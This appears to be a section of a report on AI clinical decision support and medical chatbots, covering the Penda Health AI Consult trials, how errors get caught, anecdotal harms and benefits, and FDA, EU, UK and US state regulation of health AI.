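Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult to check clinicians' work. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice. AI Consult sends clinicians' notes to GPT-4o as they type and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concern, and yellow offers advice that the clinician can ignore. Red requires the clinician to read a warning before continuing, but the clinician still makes every decision.

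*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of the tool in 15 clinics. The paper reports 39,849 visits in total, although the two groups in its table add up to 39,579. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Doctors who did not know which clinicians had it then reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

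Korom and colleagues also report that Penda would prevent one diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits with the tool, and one treatment error for every 13.9. Together, these figures imply the underlying error rates:

- Diagnosis: 1 ÷ 18.1 = 5.5 percentage points fewer errors, from about 35% of visits to 29%.
- Treatment: 1 ÷ 13.9 = 7.2 percentage points fewer errors, from about 55% of visits to 48%.

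The reviewers saw only the notes. The tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the measured improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. When Penda called patients afterwards, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI funded the study, helped analyse it and selected the reviewers.

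A later trial at Penda provides stronger evidence because its main outcome was what happened to patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Experts decided which patients' treatment had failed. None of the paper's listed authors works for OpenAI. The paper appeared on 26 June 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026).

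| | With the model | Without the model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The raw treatment failure rate was slightly higher with the model, but the adjusted odds ratio favoured the model (0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The direction changed because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, for example, 585 patients saw clinicians without the model and only 90 saw clinicians with it. Adjusting for this is reasonable, but a result that changes direction when adjusted deserves some caution. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the model led to five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

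Treatment failed so rarely that the trial would probably have missed a modest benefit. By the formula used earlier for the biology trial, a trial would need about 10,800 patients per group to reliably detect a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.5%, more than twice as many as this one had. The real number would be higher, because patients who see the same clinician tend to have similar results. For rare events such as deaths, the team reports that a trial might need more than 100,000 patients.

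The model did improve the notes. In a sample of 2,000 visits, clinicians with the model had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. But it had no clear effect on how well clinicians prescribed antibiotics for fever or managed high blood pressure. Better decisions may also make little difference for illnesses that clear up whatever the clinician does, which are common in primary care.

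### Who catches the mistake?

The Oxford, AMIE and Penda studies answer different questions because a different person had to catch the model's mistakes in each. In simplified form,

chance of harm = chance of wrong advice × chance that nobody catches it × chance that acting on it causes injury.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives dangerous advice in 2% of conversations. If a supervising doctor catches nine in ten of these mistakes, dangerous advice gets through in 0.2% of conversations. If patients alone catch one in ten, it gets through in 1.8%, nine times as often. We can therefore infer little from AMIE's results about what would happen if Google released it without supervisors, or from the Oxford results about how well a model would work with them.

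Supervising every chat would also keep doctors from seeing other patients, so a health service would save little labour this way. Checking only selected chats would take less time, but the service would need to know which ones were risky. AMIE's confidence in a diagnosis would not help much, because Brodeur and colleagues found that it did not predict whether the diagnosis was right.

When clinicians use a model as a second opinion, the more common problem may be that they don't use good advice. In the later Penda trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of the model's advice to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts judged 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it to be unjustified.

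Training and encouragement may lead clinicians to act on more of the tool's warnings. In the earlier Penda study, clinicians at first left many serious warnings unresolved, but they began acting on more after managers coached them and showed them how they compared with colleagues. Agweyu and colleagues tested the tool without added incentives to use it, which is closer to how most clinics would introduce it but may have reduced its effect.

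Physicians do not necessarily use models well either. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which physicians with a model diagnosed cases only slightly better than physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

### Injuries and benefits outside trials

Evidence that a chatbot gave bad advice is much easier to find than evidence that the advice injured someone. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of published research, describes a test in which ChatGPT answered questions that left out details, as patients' questions might. Expert and lay evaluators both judged the answer correct in only 31% of 94 cases. But the test did not measure whether anyone got a wrong diagnosis or late treatment as a result.

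In 2025, doctors in Seattle reported treating a 60-year-old man for bromide poisoning after he spent three months using sodium bromide in place of table salt. ChatGPT's role is less certain than the poisoning itself, because the man said he had consulted it but the doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, it mentioned bromide without a specific health warning, which makes his account plausible.

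Reports of benefit have similar gaps. TechRadar's *We almost let my dad sleep through a stroke* describes a Reddit post by someone whose father had a numb hand and strange speech at dinner, then seemed to recover. The family was inclined to let him sleep, but ChatGPT urged them to get emergency help, and the hospital reportedly confirmed a stroke. Nobody has verified the story, though the advice it describes matches official guidance.

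Michigan Public (2026) reports a case from Penda in which a clinical officer heard an abnormal sound in an infant's heart and referred the child. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. The officer credits AI Consult and says she would have missed the defect on any other day, though nobody can know what she would have done without the tool.

Even a complete list of such cases would not show whether chatbots do more good than harm. Suppose 1,000 people have an emergency, and 700 of them would seek help without a chatbot. If a chatbot persuades 100 of the other 300 to go to hospital and wrongly reassures 50 of the 700, then 50 more people get care overall, but 50 who would have been treated are not. The people wrongly reassured would appear in injury reports and the people persuaded to go would post their thanks, but measuring the net effect requires a control group. The Oxford trial had one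 and found no clear effect on the choice of care.

The balance also depends on what care people could otherwise get. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, according to Agweyu and colleagues, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD. A model that is worse than a doctor could still help people who have no doctor. But 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries are among people who had already reached the health system, so improving care in existing clinics may matter more than widening access. At Penda, the model cost about four cents per patient, and clinics that had it saved 15 cents per patient on antibiotics. At that price, even a small benefit to patients would be worthwhile, if a larger trial confirmed it.

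## What standard must a medical model meet, and who enforces it?

People were asking ChatGPT for medical advice long before any regulator had judged whether it was fit to provide any. Medical regulators decide whether a product needs approval mainly by its intended use, the purpose its maker offers it for. A developer that says its chatbot is not for diagnosis or treatment can therefore stay outside medical device rules, even if many people use the chatbot for both.

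### Intended use

Under US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. *General Wellness* (2026), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains how this applies to health and fitness products. If two companies sold identical software for measuring heart rate, one to help people train and the other to detect heart disease, only the second would clearly be selling a device.

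OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, the help page for ChatGPT Health, says as of early December 2026 that the product should support medical care, not replace it, and is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The page tells people with urgent symptoms to seek professional help, but it also invites users to connect their medical records and tap on a lab result to learn what it means. Someone who learns this way that a result points to diabetes has, in effect, received a possible diagnosis. The Pew survey suggests that many Americans already use chatbots to look for the cause of their symptoms.

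The FDA considers a product's advertising, user interface and function, not just its disclaimer, when deciding whether it is a wellness product. Naming specific diseases or giving treatment guidance takes a product out of that category. A health chatbot could hardly avoid doing either, but leaving the wellness category does not automatically make it a medical device. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA's purview. The agency might be able to decide that some of them do without a new law, though their developers would probably contest that decision.

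Staying outside the healthcare system also weakens privacy protection. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) notes that the US health privacy law covers data held by healthcare providers, insurers and certain others, so records a patient shares with ChatGPT lose some of the protection they had at the hospital.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

Congress removed some health software from the definition of a device in 2016, including software that supports clinicians' decisions and meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or continuous signals such as heart traces. It must work from ordinary medical information, make recommendations to a health professional, and let that professional check the basis for them. The FDA reinterpreted these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) and revised its wellness guidance in the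 same month. Together, the two documents lead to results like these:

| What the software does | Position under the FDA's guidance |
|---|---|
| Tracks sleep and exercise without mentioning disease | Not a device |
| Gives a clinician a list of treatment options, with the reasons, for a decision that is not urgent | Not a device |
| Gives a clinician a patient's risk of future heart problems, based on routine data | The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules |
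| Predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours | A device under FDA oversight |
| Recommends treatment directly to a patient | Meets the definition of a device, though the FDA may not enforce the rules for some low-risk uses |

The third row is new. In 2022, the FDA said that software giving a clinician a risk score for a specific disease was a device. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), a legal commentary, points out that the agency has chosen not to regulate such software but has not declared it exempt, and can reverse that decision.

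The fourth criterion is hard to apply to language models. Afolabi and colleagues found that many steps in a model's stated reasoning seemed to have little effect on its answer, so a clinician who checks the explanation may not be checking what produced the recommendation. The FDA asks for a plain description of how the developer built and tested the software, along with the relevant facts about the patient. A clinician could use these to compare the advice with a published guideline, which is probably a better safeguard than checking the model's stated reasoning. The FDA does not accept this safeguard for urgent decisions, because people under time pressure are more likely to follow the software without checking.

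The FDA now allows wearables to estimate measurements such as blood pressure if their makers offer them only for wellness. The device may suggest that the user see a professional, but it may not call the reading abnormal or name a disease. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people. Physicians reward nearly the opposite in HealthBench, where a good answer explains why the user needs care.

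The agency made both changes without first inviting public comment, and its commissioner at the time said they would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA had been too cautious about some low-risk software, but question whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety. The concern seems most justified for risk scores, because a clinician can't easily tell whether anyone has properly validated one.

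### Examining a model like a doctor

The FDA has not yet set a standard for generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it says is neither guidance nor a change of policy. The paper also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority to carry out the ideas in it.

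The FDA suggests judging risk by both how independently the software acts and how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a detailed account by the consultancy Innolitics, gives some of the agency's examples. Recommending a cream for poison ivy is low risk, but advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high risk, even though the software only provides information. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make such advice less directive. Advice to patients may also be rated riskier than the same advice to clinicians, because patients cannot check it. The Oxford trial, in which people chose poorly among the models' suggestions, supports this.

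A product would then go through two stages of testing. The first is a set of benchmarks covering ten areas, including whether the software recognises emergencies, asks for missing information and gives consistent answers. Sending everyone to hospital would count against it, as would refusing legitimate questions. The second stage is evidence from realistic clinical conditions. Innolitics lists five methods, in order of increasing rigour:

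1. Running the software on records of past patients.
2. Running it on current patients without showing anyone its output.
3. Having actors play patients.
4. Having clinicians judge its work on real cases.
5. Following real patients in a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

Not every product would need the fifth. The FDA would test the finished product as people will use it, not just the underlying model. This is sensible because Pu and colleagues found differences between a chatbot and the same company's API.

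The most important suggestion is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which advises device companies and has lobbied for this, argues that a study before release tests one version of a product, while monitoring continues as the product changes. This is an advantage with chatbots, because their developers often replace the underlying model. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them, and that it may need new powers to enforce monitoring.

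Monitoring can be slow to find rare errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product has a million conversations a month and gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000. If clinicians review a random 1,000 conversations a month, they will find

1,000 × (1 ÷ 10,000) = 0.1 dangerous answers a month, or one every ten months on average.

By then, users will have received about 1,000 dangerous answers. Reviewers could do much better by concentrating on conversations that mention possible emergencies, but they would still find errors only after they had reached patients.

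An FDA pilot called TEMPO already lets companies collect data from real use without first getting the usual authorisation, according to MedTech Dive. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, reported that FDA advisers at a meeting on mental health chatbots had been uneasy about a hypothetical product for treating major depression that patients could use without seeing a clinician.

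It is unclear whether the FDA has authorised any device based on generative AI. The US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not, although it had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI component. But Innolitics says the FDA cleared an UpDoc product in December 2025 that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. According to Innolitics, the model handles the conversation while fixed rules determine the medical content, so the department may not count the product as a generative AI device.

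The FDA received hundreds of comments on the paper, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber represents companies that would pay for testing, though a delay would also affect patients.

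### Britain and the European Union

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency also looks first at what the maker intends a product to do. It is unlikely to count a general chatbot sold without medical claims as a medical device, but would probably count one that a company adapts or advertises for diagnosis.

EU law works similarly, and treats a product's instructions and promotional material as evidence of its purpose. If software provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, an outside body generally has to assess it before sale. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, a category meant to include many AI medical devices, but the EU has postponed those duties, so for now these devices are regulated mainly under the older device rules. A general chatbot may fall outside both sets of rules, although its developer still has the duties for general-purpose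 models described earlier.

OpenAI offers ChatGPT Health only in the United States, but people elsewhere can still put medical questions to the ordinary chatbot.

### State laws and pilots

American states can also regulate chatbots through medical licensing laws, which cover who practises medicine or claims to be qualified to do so. A statement of intended use on a help page is a much weaker defence if the chatbot tells a patient it is a doctor.

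*The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), a review by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that some states restrict what chatbots can do and whether they can use professional titles. California, for example, bars AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed professional. In May 2026, Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine filed a complaint that the firm calls the first action of its kind by a state medical board.

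Other states are letting AI do more. Holland & Knight describe "sandbox" programmes, in which a state relaxes some of its rules for a supervised experiment, to allow AI-supported prescribing with defined human oversight. In a pilot Utah announced in January 2026, an AI system can renew some prescriptions. Renewals are a sensible place to start because a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. The main risk is that the patient's condition has changed, so the system has to ask the right questions and refer the patient to a person when necessary.

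Courts can also hold developers to account, but only after someone has been harmed. In January 2026, companies settled five lawsuits by families who alleged that chatbots had contributed to suicides and mental health crises among teenagers. A settlement does not establish that a chatbot caused the harm, but the prospect of more lawsuits gives developers a reason to add safeguards that no regulator requires.

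### Medical standards and biological thresholds

The rules for medicine and biology differ in what they ask and in who writes them:

| | Biological thresholds | Medical device standards |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the model too capable to release without stronger safeguards? | Is the product safe and effective enough for its purpose? |
| Author | The developer | Legislators and regulators |
| What evaluators test | Mainly the model, often without its safeguards | The finished product |
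| Response to uncertainty | The developer may add safeguards as a precaution | The maker may have to provide more evidence before sale |
| Main gap | The developer judges its own model | A general chatbot can fall outside the rules |

Medical standards are stronger than biological thresholds for the products they cover, because a company cannot rewrite them or decide for itself that it has met them. But they don't apply to the chatbots most people use, whereas biological thresholds cover every leading model from the companies that have adopted them.

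No developer appears to have published a minimum level of medical performance for releasing a health product. OpenAI publishes HealthBench scores and says its models have improved, but it has not said what score would have been too low. In biology, by contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed in writing to act when a model reaches a certain level of capability.

Medical performance is harder to reduce to one level because a model can be good at explaining test results and bad at triage. But a developer could still set a few minimum standards for the most dangerous errors. If OpenAI had promised that ChatGPT Health would under-triage no more than 5% of emergencies in a specified test, then when Ramaswamy and colleagues reported 52%, OpenAI would have had to show that its own test gave a better result or fix the product. Without a published standard, critics and developers can argue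 indefinitely about a bad result.

### Should developers have to run trials first?

The case for requiring trials before release is that cheaper tests have been misleading. A benchmark would have missed the main finding of the Oxford trial, that people were worse at naming relevant conditions with the models than without them. A control group is also harder to form after release, because almost anyone can use the product.

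The case against is that delay can cost lives if the product works. Let *p* be the chance that a product does more harm than good. If a trial would reliably reveal this, it is worth waiting for when

*p* × harm before withdrawal > (1 − *p*) × benefit lost during the trial.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a good product would save 100 lives a year and a bad one would cause 300 deaths a year. A trial takes a year, and without one nobody would notice the harm for three years. Releasing a bad product would then cause 900 deaths, and delaying a good one would lead to 100, so the trial is worthwhile if *p* is above 100 ÷ (100 + 900), or 10%. If monitoring could expose a bad product within three months, releasing it would cause only 75 deaths, and the trial would be worthwhile only if *p* were above 57%. The case for the FDA's proposed trade therefore depends on how quickly monitoring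 would find a problem.

People without a doctor have more to lose from delay. If the good product would save 400 lives a year because its users had no other source of care, the trial would be worthwhile only if *p* were above about 31%. The same chatbot could help these users but harm others by persuading them not to see a doctor they could easily reach. A trial should therefore include both groups and compare the product with what each would otherwise use.

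The example also wrongly assumes that a trial could detect the harm. With ten million users, 300 deaths a year is 3 per 100,000, far too few for any realistic trial to measure. Trials would have to measure something more common, such as whether people with serious symptoms seek care in time, which is still much closer to what matters than a benchmark score.

A strict rule could also backfire if it applied only to products that claim a medical purpose. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, says that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". If companies can avoid paying for a trial by saying their product doesn't diagnose, more of them will do so, and patients will use much the same product with less evidence behind it. Regulators could instead consider how people can be expected to use a product. They would then have to decide which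 products to cover, since people also diagnose themselves with search engines.

Developers often give a new feature to some users before others, and they could avoid much of the delay by turning this gradual release into a trial. If they chose the first users at random and, with consent, followed both groups for a few months, they would have a control group while still giving some users the feature immediately. This would suit a dedicated health feature better than a general chatbot, because the control group could still ask the ordinary chatbot the same questions. The trial would therefore measure only what the new feature adds, which is what a company needs to know before offering it to everyone.
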